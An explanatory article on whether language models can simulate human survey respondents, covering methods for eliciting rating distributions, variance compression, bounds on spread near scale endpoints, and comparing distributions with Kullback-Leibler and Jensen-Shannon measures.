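# Rating distributions as a test of whether language models can simulate human respondents

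## Simulated respondents and the ratings they give

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey or rating task as a person would. The researcher usually begins the prompt with a persona, a description of the person to be simulated. It may include a few demographic facts, the person's earlier survey answers or an interview transcript. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) use the term "digital twin" when the material comes from one real individual and the model has to predict that individual's answers. Psychologists, economists, sociologists and marketing researchers have tried simulated respondents, according to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025).

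*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a separate prompt for each survey participant. The prompt contains a country and a year, a profile made up of that participant's answers to several survey questions, and a new question with its answer options. It ends with an instruction to predict the most likely answer.

Researchers are interested in simulated respondents partly because real surveys are getting harder to run. Wang, Guo and McCarty report in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research* (2026) that response rates in US federal economic surveys fell by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points in a decade. Online panels also attract fraudulent entries. Model answers are cheap and arrive almost at once. They also offer a guess about people whom surveys tend to miss, such as elites, small minorities, or the households that a hurricane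 hit hardest. The most modest use is in a pilot, where a researcher tries out question wordings on simulated respondents and looks for tasks that people might misunderstand before running the real study on people. A bad simulation wastes some effort there, but the human data can still correct it. Simulated answers that replace human data have to be much more accurate, because there is no human data to correct them.

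The idea of simulating survey respondents with a language model started with "silicon sampling", which Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced in *Out of One, Many* (2022; journal version 2023). They described participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey, in short first-person backstories ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") and gave these to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. They then recorded the probability the model assigned to each candidate's name after the words "In 2016, I voted for". The probability of a vote for Donald Trump averaged 0.432 across all the backstories, compared with 0.477 among the human participants. For Mitt Romney in 2012, the figures were 0.391 and 0.404.

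A choice between two candidates is an easier test than a rating scale, however, because once one candidate's share is right, the whole distribution is right. On a seven-point scale, the average can be right while the distribution is wrong, yet most later work also compared averages, as Moon, Kim and colleagues point out in *Beyond Averages* (2026). In one comparison of moral judgments, the simulated and human averages had a correlation of .95. But Moon and colleagues, who studied purchases of instant noodles, included a deliberately simple predictor that gives every simulated shopper the human average for the condition. Its error on the average number of packs is zero and its correlation with the human averages is 1.0, although all its shoppers in a given condition buy the same amount. Comparing averages therefore can't show whether simulated responses vary as much as human ones. Researchers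 have begun to compare whole distributions, using measures such as the Jensen-Shannon distance, to find out whether the distributions also agree when the averages do.

### What a rating records

On a rating scale, a person expresses an opinion by choosing one of a few ordered points, for example from 1 ("totally disagree") to 5 ("totally agree"). *Constrained Dual Scaling for Detecting Response Styles in Categorical Data* separates this into two steps, in which the respondent forms an opinion and then maps it onto the scale. People differ in both steps. Two people who feel equally strongly may choose 4 and 5, and one rating from each is not enough to distinguish them from two people whose opinions differ.

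The rating distribution is the share of answers that fall on each point of the scale, and the endpoints are the lowest and highest options. A distribution may cover one item or pool many. For one item, human ratings vary because people differ. Pooled ratings also vary because some items deserve higher ratings than others, so a model could produce a wide pooled distribution even if its rating for each item never changed between runs.

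The simplest way to get a rating from a model is to ask for a number on the scale, which is called direct rating. A single number has no spread, so to compare distributions the researcher has to get more information from the model, and what the spread means depends on the method used.

### Ways of getting a distribution from a model

The obvious way to simulate many respondents is to run the same prompt many times. Answers can differ between runs because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software then draws one token at random using those probabilities. Raising a setting called the sampling temperature makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it makes them more lopsided. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it uses the probabilities exactly as the model computed them.

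A hundred runs of a language model are closer to one person answering the same question a hundred times, with no memory of the earlier answers, than to a hundred people. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) ran each of their prompts 20 times on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They point out that variation between runs is noise around a single judgment, whereas variation between people reflects real differences in how they interpret a sentence. Raising the temperature did not produce human-like variation, and on a subset of their items the answers stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2.

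Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer at random in stated proportions. On some of these tasks, the two leading options differed by 14 in their logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. Temperature divides that gap. To get a 70/30 split, the divided gap must equal the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85, which takes a temperature near 17, but the interface allows no more than 2. Even if a higher temperature did widen the spread of answers, the extra spread would come from the setting and carry no information about how much people disagree.

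Running one prompt per persona looks much more like a survey. The total variance is then the variance between the average answers of different personas plus the average variance within a persona. Human samples contain both, since people of the same age, sex, income and party still disagree. Jang and colleagues tested simulated respondents on questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, running each persona-question pair 50 times. The answer never changed in 57% of the pairs, and in 80% one answer came up in more than 90% of the runs. That leaves very little variance within personas. The remaining variance comes mostly from how the model associates answers with the six demographic facts in the prompt.

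The wording of the prompt can make this worse. Suppose that 60 of 100 people with the same profile would agree with a statement. If the prompt asks for the most likely answer, the correct response for each person is "agree", so the simulated group agrees unanimously. The distribution is then badly wrong, even though each prediction was the best available for the individual.

Some researchers instead ask the model to simulate many respondents in one call. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) contrasts this "fast" silicon sampling with the conventional "slow" kind, in which researchers generate answers one at a time and reset the model after each set of prompts. Answers in a batch are not independent draws, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. This may make the answers more varied, but their spread should not be read as variation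 among separate decisions, since the model composed them as a list.

Instead of sampling answers, researchers can read the probabilities of the answer tokens directly. Argyle and colleagues did this for vote choice, adding together the probabilities of tokens that stand for the same answer, such as "Donald" and "donald". When each answer is a single token, repeated runs at temperature 1 would converge on these probabilities, so their spread means the same thing as the spread across runs, without the sampling error. However, many leading models do not expose the probabilities, as *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) notes, and a model's first token may begin a phrase like "My answer is" instead of giving the answer. The results can also depend on how the answer options are presented. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) reversed the options and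 replaced them with letters, then checked whether the same simulated person still gave the same answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, first-token probabilities from the largest models scored 0.27. The same models scored 0.74 when the software forced them to write out one valid option.

Researchers can instead ask a model for the population's average rating ("what would people rate this, on average?"). The reply is a single number that can be compared with a human average, but it has no spread to compare with the spread of human ratings. Repeating the request a hundred times would only show how much the model's estimates of the average vary, and good estimates should hardly vary even when people disagree strongly.

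The last option is to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each answer. No answers are sampled, and the spread in the reply is the model's forecast of human disagreement. This works surprisingly well, given how little the models' individual answers vary. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests to Llama 3.3 70B for one destination from Indianapolis airport produced two distinct destinations, while a single request for a distribution produced 35.

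Variety alone proves little, but comparisons with human data point the same way. Several of them use total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option before two distributions matched (0 for a perfect match, 1 for no overlap). Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, gave models a demographic group to represent and compared three methods:

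| Method, with GPT-4 | Average distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 |
| A written sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 |
| Answer-token probabilities | 0.550 |
| No model: equal shares for every option | 0.363 |

GPT-4's token probabilities did worse than assuming that every option is equally popular. Even thirty draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average, so part of the error in the second row comes from the list being so short.

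Jang and colleagues found a similar gap on their Pew questions, with a distance of 0.22 for stated percentages and 0.46 for one run per persona. Drawing the personas from the people who had actually answered each question did not help. Ahnert and colleagues asked for a separate set of percentages for each persona and averaged them. This consistently gave the best match to human distributions in a comparison of eight methods and ten open models, covering 32 million simulated answers. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, so the exact distances deserve less weight than the ranking of the methods.

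A single forecast of percentages for the whole population contains no individuals, so a researcher cannot check whether the people who favour one policy also favour another. As Jang and colleagues concede, nobody can verify the forecast in advance for a new population with no human data.

### Other effects that move ratings toward the middle or the ends

Average human ratings are often closer to the middle of the scale than a model's ratings of the same items. This is called human mean-regression, an unfortunate name because "regression to the mean" already means something else in statistics.

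That older idea concerns repeated measurement. If a clinic measures blood pressure in a group of patients and picks out those with the highest readings, they will tend to have lower readings next time, with or without treatment. *The need to control for regression to the mean* attributes this to random error, which accounts for part of each extreme reading. The group as a whole need not become any less varied. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, the effect arises when two paired measures correlate imperfectly, so it can also affect comparisons between models and humans. An analyst who selects the items that a model rated most extremely should expect the human averages for those items to be less extreme, relative to their own spread. If the analyst selects by the human averages instead, the model's ratings will look less extreme. Analysing all the items avoids this selection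 effect.

The central tendency effect, in which judgments shift toward the middle of the range a person has been seeing, arises within a single session. The psychologist H. L. Hollingworth published a demonstration in 1910. Observers saw a square of card for five seconds, waited five more, and then picked its match from 30 squares on a wall. The cards came in series of five sizes, and Hollingworth gradually moved the series upward by dropping the smallest card and adding a larger one. On average, observers underestimated a 7 cm square by 0.21 cm when it was the largest in its series and overestimated it by 0.31 cm when it was the smallest.

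This is not necessarily a flaw. *Past visual experiences weigh in on body size estimation* presents a later account in which the observer combines a noisy impression with a prior expectation centred on the average. The ideal weight on the expectation is

w = (1/σ²ₚ) / (1/σ²ₚ + 1/σ²ₗ),

where σ²ₚ is the variance of the expectation and σ²ₗ that of the impression. The noisier the impression, the more the average should count. Judgments become biased toward the middle, but they also become less erratic, and the total error can fall.

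Response styles, by contrast, are habits of the person filling in the form. Some people favour the endpoints whatever the item, some favour the midpoint, and some tend to agree with any statement. *Validity of Three IRT Models* describes evidence that these habits are stable over time and across questionnaires. According to Schoenmakers, Bolsinova and Tijmstra (2025), in *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles*, endpoint answering generally increases variance and midpoint answering reduces it, while a habit of agreeing can raise the average on positively worded items and reduce the variance. A sample of people contains a mixture of these habits, which repeated runs of one model under one prompt lack.

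Human averages can be closer to the middle of the scale than a model's ratings even without any of these effects, because an average reaches an endpoint only if everyone chooses it. If most people rate an act 7 out of 7 and a few rate it 3, the average falls below 7. A model that answers 7 every time then looks extreme by comparison, even though 7 was also the most common human answer.

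## How samples with the same average can differ in spread

Suppose a sample of people and two sets of simulated respondents, Model A and Model B, answer the same item on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers at each point, the average, and the standard deviation (SD), which measures how far answers typically lie from the average.

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
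| Human | .10 | .15 | .20 | .30 | .25 | 3.45 | 1.28 |
| Model A | 0 | 0 | .55 | .45 | 0 | 3.45 | 0.50 |
| Model B | .3875 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .6125 | 3.45 | 1.95 |

The human average is (1 × .10) + (2 × .15) + (3 × .20) + (4 × .30) + (5 × .25) = 3.45. The variance is the average of the squared ratings minus the square of the average, which for the human ratings is 13.55 − 11.90 = 1.65. The SD is the square root of the variance, 1.28. The same calculation gives a variance of 12.15 − 11.90 = 0.25 for Model A and 15.70 − 11.90 = 3.80 for Model B.

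A comparison of averages would give both models a perfect score, even though Model A's sample contains no strong views and Model B's is split into two opposed camps with no answers in between. The SD ratio (the SD of the model's answers divided by the SD of the human answers) is 0.39 for Model A and 1.52 for Model B. Measures that compare whole distributions also distinguish the three samples, as the next section shows.

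Model A's ratings have the smallest spread possible for whole-number ratings that average 3.45, and Model B's have the largest. Mixtures of the two produce every variance in between. A researcher who knows only that the average is 3.45 can therefore narrow the SD to between 0.50 and 1.95, but no further.

Model A has the more familiar fault, called variance compression. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which synthetic samples matched human averages but varied too little. The averages in the example match exactly only for simplicity. In *Synthetic social data*, Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2026) gave six models persona prompts and 15 questions from the World Values Survey, and 94.4% of the 90 model averages differed significantly from the human ones. Large samples can make even small differences significant, so their comparison with small human samples is more informative.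 One randomly chosen person's answer was closer to the population average than the synthetic average was in 47.5% of cases, and the average of 16 people was closer in more than 86%.

### The limit on spread near an endpoint

Model B has the largest possible variance because all its answers are endpoints. To derive the limit, take any rating x on a scale from a to b. Neither b − x nor x − a can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Now average that product over all the ratings, writing m for their average and σ² for their variance. The average of x² is σ² + m², so

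average of (b − x)(x − a) = (a + b)m − ab − (σ² + m²) = (b − m)(m − a) − σ².

For ratings x between a and b, with average m and variance σ², the average of (b − x)(x − a) is (b − m)(m − a) − σ². Since this average can't be negative, σ² is at most (b − m)(m − a). The variance reaches this limit only if every rating is a or b. For an average of 3.45 on a 1 to 5 scale, the limit is 1.55 × 2.45 = 3.80, which is Model B's variance.

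Mestdagh (2017) reaches the same result in *Sidelining the mean* by adjusting pairs of ratings. Moving two ratings between the endpoints farther apart by equal amounts, such as changing two 3s to a 2 and a 4, raises the variance without changing the average. This can be repeated until at most one rating is left between the endpoints. That leftover rating lowers the maximum variance slightly in a small sample but makes no practical difference in a large one.

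The maximum possible SD is largest when the average is at the middle of the scale, and it falls to zero at the ends. On a 1 to 5 scale, it is 2 for an average of 3 and 0.87 for an average of 4.8. Ratings that average more than about 4.53 cannot have an SD as high as the human SD of 1.28 in the example.

This matters because researchers often report extremity bias and low variance in model ratings as if they were separate faults. Extremity bias means that model ratings lie nearer the endpoints than human ratings of the same items. Suppose people give an item an average of 4.0 with an SD of 1.0. Their variance is then one third of the limit, which is 1 × 3 = 3. If a model averages 4.8 and its variance is also one third of the limit for its average, its variance is 0.25 and its SD is 0.50. The SD ratio is then 0.50 only because the model's average is nearer the endpoint. Although an average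 near an endpoint forces a small spread, a small spread can occur at any average, as Model A shows.

One remedy is to report the share of possible variance:

σ² / ((b − m)(m − a)).

This gives 0.43 for the humans, 0.07 for Model A and 1 for Model B. Mestdagh's relative SD is calculated the same way, but with SDs instead of variances. *Coefficients of Variation in Variables with Bounded Scales* (2017) also divides the SD by the square root of (b − m)(m − a), and *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables* compares the inequality of health indicators with the maximum possible for their averages.

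Pellett and Valbuena (2025), in *Disentangling dispersion from mean reveals true heterogeneity-diversity relationships*, give an ecological example of what can go wrong without such a correction. In data from Catalonia, the number of breeding bird species appeared to rise and then fall as the land's elevation became more varied. When they removed the part of the variation that depended on average elevation, the number of species kept rising as the remaining variation increased.

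The correction works less well for survey ratings. Pellett and Valbuena prove that their measure is independent of the average for certain continuous distributions, but ratings are whole numbers, so their variance has a minimum as well as a maximum. At an average of 4.9 on a 1 to 5 scale, the variance must be at least 0.09, which is already 23% of the maximum. If every answer is 5, the variance and the maximum are both zero, so their ratio is undefined. The correction also doesn't penalize a model for getting the average wrong, so researchers need to report the averages too.

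### Spread within items and between items

So far the spread has been that of one item. When a researcher pools several items, the law of total variance splits the pooled variance into two parts:

total variance = average variance within items + variance of the item averages.

The variance of the item averages is also called the variance between items. In the next example, people and a model each rate two items the same number of times on a 1 to 5 scale. On the first item, the shares of human ratings from 1 to 5 are .05, .05, .15, .35 and .40, and on the second the order is reversed. The model's ratings of the first item are 4 (a share of .60) and 5 (.40), and its ratings of the second are 2 (.60) and 1 (.40).

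| | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average of first item | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Average of second item | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Variance within items | 1.20 | 0.24 |
| Variance between items | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| Total variance | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Both columns have a pooled average of 3 and the same pooled variance. But the model's variance is only a fifth of the human variance within items and almost twice the human variance between items, so checking only the pooled SD would not reveal the difference.

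Both errors can occur when a model gives the most common human answer too often. A model that always gave that answer would rate the first item 5 and the second item 1. Its variance within items would be zero, and its variance between items would be 4. A weaker tendency can have a similar effect. When the most common answer is an endpoint of the scale, shifting other answers to it moves the item's average toward that endpoint and usually reduces the variance within the item.

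There is plenty of evidence of low spread within items. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared human participants' answers with persona-based model answers in four public datasets. The median SD ratio across items was 0.63, 0.58 and 0.49 in three of them. It was 0.99 in the fourth, an American election survey, but that figure is based on four attitude items. In the dataset with the ratio of 0.49, the model also gave every participant the same answer on another 28 outcomes. The median excludes these outcomes, so it understates the problem a little.

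Without personas, answers can have no spread across runs. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten commercial models 53 questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each. Depending on the model, between 15% and 77% of the questions got the same answer every time. Anyone who treated those runs as a sample of different people, which they were not meant to be, would find unanimous agreement on those questions.

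*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) comes closest to showing both errors together. It uses a Rasch model, a standard tool in test development that predicts each answer from the gap between a person's level on some trait and an item's difficulty. When the same 200 personas answered repeatedly, their answers varied only about a third as much as the Rasch model of the human data implied. A separate Rasch model of the language model's own answers gave a wider spread of item difficulties than the human data did. The two findings are related, because a Rasch model measures difficulty in units that depend on how random the answers are, so more predictable answers widen the spread of difficulties.

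A model's answers can have about the same spread as human answers and still assign opinions to the wrong people. In one of the datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, fine-tuning a model on people's earlier answers raised the spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the fine-tuned model was worse at predicting how a particular person's answer to a particular question would differ from the average. The correlation between its item averages and the human ones also fell, from .77 to .59.

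### What a correlation across items leaves out

Researchers often test simulated respondents by correlating people's average rating of each item with the model's. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that use simulated answers and found that 35 tested agreement on averages and nothing stricter.

Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, whatever the slope of that line. Take five items with human averages of 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, and a model that doesn't merely copy them but moves each one half as far again from the midpoint, to 1.5, 2.25, 3, 3.75 and 4.5. The correlation is exactly 1, but the slope of the model averages on the human averages is 1.5. In general,

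slope = r × (SD of the model averages / SD of the human averages),

where r is the correlation. With r near 1, the slope is close to the ratio of the two SDs, so a slope well above 1 means that the model has stretched the distances between items.

*Machine individuality* (2026) compares models' ratings of words with published human ratings, which sometimes used a different scale. The comparison needed no rescaling, because converting from one scale to another by multiplying and adding constants leaves r unchanged. But a stretch is also a multiplication, so correlation can't detect one when both sets of ratings use the same scale.

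This happens with real ratings. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models compared with 940 people across 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages, but the models tended to rate good actions as better and bad actions as worse than people did. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), 34 models rated 12 fictional people and agreed closely on their order, but the standard deviation of a model's ratings ranged from 1.10 to 2.41.

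The slope has weaknesses too. If r is .77 and the SD of the model's averages is 1.2 times the human SD, the slope is only 0.92, even though the model's averages are more spread out than the human ones. Small human samples lower the slope further by adding random error to the human averages. Reporting the two SDs of the item averages together with the slope is therefore safer.

Even the slope contains no information about spread within items, because researchers calculate it from item averages. In the study of noodle purchases described earlier, Moon and colleagues tested a predictor that gave every shopper the average for the condition, and another that used the pooled human distribution in all 12 conditions. The second couldn't distinguish between promotions, and they scored its correlation with the human averages as zero, so a ranking by correlation would have put it near the bottom. It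 still came closer to the human distributions of packs bought than any of the ten language models did, although it was hard to beat because the promotions changed people's purchases only modestly.

### Why human averages lie nearer the middle

A slope above 1 does not by itself show that the model exaggerates, because several things can draw human averages inward.

The simplest explanation is real disagreement, which keeps an average off the endpoint even when most people choose it. If the average on a 1 to 5 scale is 4.8, at most 5% of people can have answered 1, because each answer of 1 instead of 5 lowers the average by 4 points divided by the sample size. At most 10% can have answered 3 or lower. An average this close to the endpoint requires near-unanimity, which is rare on most questions researchers ask. When the disagreement is real, the human average is accurate, and a more extreme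 model average leaves out the minority who disagree.

The central tendency effect changes individual ratings as well as their average. Suppose each person's rating is a weighted average of an expected rating of 3, with weight 0.2, and the impression the item makes, with weight 0.8. An impression of 4.6 then becomes a rating of 4.28. If a model had the same impressions but gave no weight to the expected rating, the slope of its averages on the human averages would be 1/0.8, or 1.25. Hollingworth demonstrated the effect for judgments of the size of squares, and it may not be equally strong for opinions.

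The distribution of ratings can help distinguish disagreement from a strong central tendency. When people disagree, many still choose the endpoint and a minority answers elsewhere. When they have a strong central tendency, few choose the endpoint and most ratings are a step or two inside it. Two human samples could have the same average for these different reasons, but a model that always chose the endpoint would be closer to most people's answers in the sample with disagreement.

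### Careless answers

Some participants click without reading. If a share c of them choose every point on the scale with equal probability, their average is the midpoint, and the sample average becomes

(1 − c) × attentive average + c × midpoint.

On a scale from −4 to +4, random answers should average 0. If attentive people average 3.5 on an item and 10% of the sample answers at random, the overall average is 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15. Every other item's average also shrinks toward 0 by 10%. If a model matched the attentive people perfectly, its item averages would have a correlation of 1 with those of the full human sample but a slope of 1.11, so the model would appear to exaggerate.

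The effect on spread is much larger. Suppose half of the attentive people answer 3 and half answer 4, for an SD of 0.50. Adding 10% random answers raises the SD to 1.41. The same perfect model would now have an SD ratio of 0.35.

Careless answers are not always random. People who tick the midpoint all the way down a page also pull averages toward the middle, while those who tick "strongly agree" throughout pull them toward that end. People who misread the direction of the scale shift the average twice as far as the same number of random clickers would. If 5% of participants reverse their answers, an average of 3.5 again becomes 3.15.

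One view is that a good simulation should leave out careless answers. Researchers who want to know what people think have no use for clicks that express no opinion, and they use attention checks to find and remove them from real surveys. Simulating such clicks would add measurement error to data that would otherwise be free of it. On this view, the model should be compared with only the attentive respondents in the human sample.

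The other answer is yes, if the purpose is to forecast the data that a real survey will return. Researchers often run a pilot study to estimate how many participants the main study needs. The number needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so in the example, researchers who simulated only attentive people would plan for about one eighth as many participants as the real survey required. Ahn and colleagues likewise argue that the standard depends on the purpose. A simulation needs a realistic spread if it is used to study how common different answers are, but not if it is used to estimate a population average.

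Both answers are reasonable, depending on the purpose, but it is a mistake to simulate only attentive people and then compare the results with data that still includes inattentive participants. Researchers who used attention checks can make the comparison twice, with and without the participants who failed.

Missing noise is unlikely to explain all of the variance compression. In one of the datasets that Ahn and colleagues used, more than 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Of the variance in how people departed from the item averages, 61.2% was stable and 38.8% was noise, which would include careless clicks, changes of mind and wavering between neighbouring options. A simulation that reproduced all the stable differences and none of the noise would have an SD ratio of about 0.78, the square root of .612. The model's median ratio in that dataset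 was 0.58.

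## Comparing smoothed rating distributions with Jensen-Shannon distance

Researchers can compare two whole rating distributions by calculating a single number for how far apart they are, such as the Jensen-Shannon distance. Some smooth the ratings first, which turns a finite set of answers into a continuous curve or a table without empty cells. A useful measure should separate the human ratings from those of both Model A, which answered only 3 or 4, and Model B, which answered only 1 or 5, even though all three samples averaged 3.45 on a 1 to 5 scale.

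### Turning ratings into a curve

Kernel density estimation places a small hump over each rating and adds the humps together. For n ratings x₁ to xₙ, the height of the curve at any point x is

f(x) = (1 / nh) × Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h).

K is the shape of the hump, usually the standard normal curve, and h is the bandwidth, which sets the hump's width. Each hump has an area of 1/n, so the area under the whole curve is 1.

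The bandwidth, h, has a large effect on the smoothed curve. A very narrow bandwidth leaves a spike at each whole number, while a very wide one makes a sample split between 1 and 5 look as if it contained many moderate answers. With a normal kernel, equal numbers of ratings at two neighbouring points merge into a single peak once h reaches 0.5. Below that, the curve dips between the points, but the dips are not meaningful because respondents could not choose values such as 3.5.

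A common rule of thumb sets the bandwidth h to 1.06 × SD × n^(−1/5). It suits continuous measurements with a roughly normal distribution, but it works badly for comparing simulated respondents with people, because their SDs differ. With 100 ratings in each sample, the rule gives a bandwidth of 0.54 for the human ratings, 0.21 for Model A and 0.82 for Model B. Software that applies the rule to each sample separately would therefore smooth the human ratings more than twice as much as Model A's. If a model gives the same answer every time, the SD and the bandwidth are zero, so there is no curve. The bandwidth also shrinks as the sample grows, so the curve for a simulation with many thousands of answers has a separate spike at each rating. Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing one bandwidth for both samples and reporting it.

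Smoothed curves can also be used only for illustration. In *LLM-Mirror* (2024), Kim, Jeong and colleagues plotted kernel density curves of human and GPT-4o answers on a seven-point scale, but they calculated the distances between the two sets of answers from the response frequencies.

### The leak past the endpoints

The kernel formula lets a hump extend past the end of the scale. On a 1 to 5 scale, half of the hump for a rating of 5 lies above 5, whatever the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 0.5, only 2.3% of the hump for a rating of 4 lies above 5, and almost none of the hump for a rating of 3 does.

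The size of the leak therefore depends mainly on how many ratings are endpoints. At this bandwidth, 1% of Model A's curve lies outside the scale, compared with 19% of the human curve and 50% of Model B's. The problem is worst for a model with extremity bias, which is often what the researcher wants to measure. The leak also distorts the comparison with humans, because such a model's curve loses much more area than the human curve does.

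Truncation is the easiest correction. The researcher cuts off the curve at the endpoints of the scale and divides what remains by its area, so that the total area is 1 again. But this doesn't restore the endpoint ratings to their original weight. Suppose 60% of a model's ratings are 5s and 40% are 4s. After the cut, the 5s keep an area of 0.30 and the 4s keep 0.39, so the 5s make up only 43% of the corrected curve, and the model's ratings look less extreme than they are. Dividing each rating's hump by the fraction of its area that lies on the scale avoids this.

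Researchers can truncate a curve without meaning to. The Jensen-Shannon distance function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, rescales its inputs to sum to 1. Anyone who gives it the heights of an uncorrected curve between 1 and 5 therefore gets a truncated comparison.

Reflection folds the leaked area back onto the scale, as if the endpoints were mirrors. For a scale from a to b, the corrected curve is

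f(x) + f(2a − x) + f(2b − x), for x between a and b.

When the bandwidth is small compared with the scale, practically no area falls outside the scale after reflection, so each rating keeps its full weight. But the answers still move inward. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the reflected curve for a rating of 5 has an average of 4.6. Averages, SDs and endpoint shares should therefore be calculated from the original ratings, even when the distance is calculated from the curves.

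### Adding counts instead

On a five-point scale, a researcher can skip the curve and add a small number c to the count of answers at every point. If Nᵢ of n answers fall on point i of a k-point scale, the smoothed share is

(Nᵢ + c) / (n + kc).

*Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) analyses an estimator that uses this formula. If Model A gave 100 answers and c is 0.5, each of the three ratings it never used gets a share of 0.5/102.5, or about 0.5%. The share of 3s falls from 55% to 54.1%.

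Adding counts can't put probability outside the scale, but it ignores the order of the ratings. Model A gave no 1s or 5s, so both ratings get the same share, even though 5 is next to the popular 4. Kernel smoothing would give 5 a larger share than 1.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence and empty cells

The reason for filling empty cells is clearest from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure on which the Jensen-Shannon divergence builds. For two distributions P and Q, it is

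D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x)).

For each point on the scale, the formula takes the logarithm of the share in P divided by the share in Q. It multiplies each logarithm by the share in P and adds the results, counting points with no answers in P as zero. With base-2 logarithms, the total is in bits. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The order of P and Q matters. Taking Model A as P and the human sample as Q gives 1.07 bits. Swapping them gives infinity, because the formula then divides by zero for the answers 1, 2 and 5, which some people chose and Model A never did. A model that never uses an option gets this infinite score even if only one person in a thousand chose it.

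Adding a count c to each option makes the divergence finite, but its value depends heavily on the amount added. If Model A has 100 answers, the divergence from the human sample to the model is 1.67 bits when c is 1 and 2.14 bits when c is 0.5. Adding 10⁻¹⁰ to each share instead gives 14.9 bits. These differences come entirely from how each method treats options the model never chose.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence and distance

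Lin (1991), in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, introduced a class of measures that don't require both distributions to use the same points. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M).

M is zero only where P and Q are both zero, so the formula never divides a positive share by zero. Swapping P and Q does not change the divergence. Since M is everywhere at least half of P and at least half of Q, the ratios P/M and Q/M are never more than 2, and their base-2 logarithms are never more than 1. The divergence therefore lies between 0, for identical distributions, and 1, for distributions with no answers in common.

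The calculation for the human sample and Model A goes as follows.

| Rating | Human | Model A | M | Contribution to the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .10 | 0 | .05 | .050 |
| 2 | .15 | 0 | .075 | .075 |
| 3 | .20 | .55 | .375 | .061 |
| 4 | .30 | .45 | .375 | .011 |
| 5 | .25 | 0 | .125 | .125 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | .322 |

A point that only one sample uses adds half of that sample's share of ratings at that point to the total. The three points that Model A never uses account for .25 of the total of .32. The same calculation for the human sample and Model B gives .45.

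The divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that a single rating provides about whether it came from the people or the model, when both sources are equally likely. A value of 1 means that every rating identifies its source.

Many ratings from the same source provide more evidence than one. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, prove how many are enough for someone who knows both distributions to identify the source. For a divergence of d and an error rate of at most ε, it is enough to have

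ln(1/ε) / (d × ln 2)

independent ratings. With an error rate of 5%, a divergence of .10 needs no more than 44 ratings, and a divergence of .01 no more than 433. Even a divergence that looks tiny can therefore be easy to detect in a survey of ordinary size.

The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence. It is .57 for Model A and .67 for Model B. *A new metric for probability distributions* (Endres and Schindelin, 2003) gave the mathematical basis for calling it a distance. A true distance must satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that going from P to Q through a third distribution is never shorter than going directly. The divergence doesn't satisfy this. It is 1 between a sample of all 1s and a sample of all 5s, but .31 between either of these and a sample with half of each, so the indirect route adds up to only .62. The square roots add up to 1.12, which is longer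 than the direct distance of 1.

Adding the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions gives a symmetric measure, but it can still violate the triangle inequality. In an example from *Turning K-L divergence into a metric*, this measure is 0.270 between probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, while its values between 0.1 and 0.2 and between 0.2 and 0.3 add up to only 0.135.

The triangle inequality is useful when a researcher has more than one human sample. If two human samples are .10 apart and a model is .57 from one of them, the model must be between .47 and .67 from the other. Adding and subtracting divergences does not give such limits.

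Smoothing is optional for either version. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026), which compares the solutions that people and models give to puzzles, uses unsmoothed shares for the Jensen-Shannon distance. It adds smoothing only for a correlation between the logarithms of the shares, since zero has no logarithm. Smoothing can lower the Jensen-Shannon result. For Model A, again with 100 answers, adding half a count to each point reduces the divergence from .32 to .28, and adding a full count reduces it to .25.

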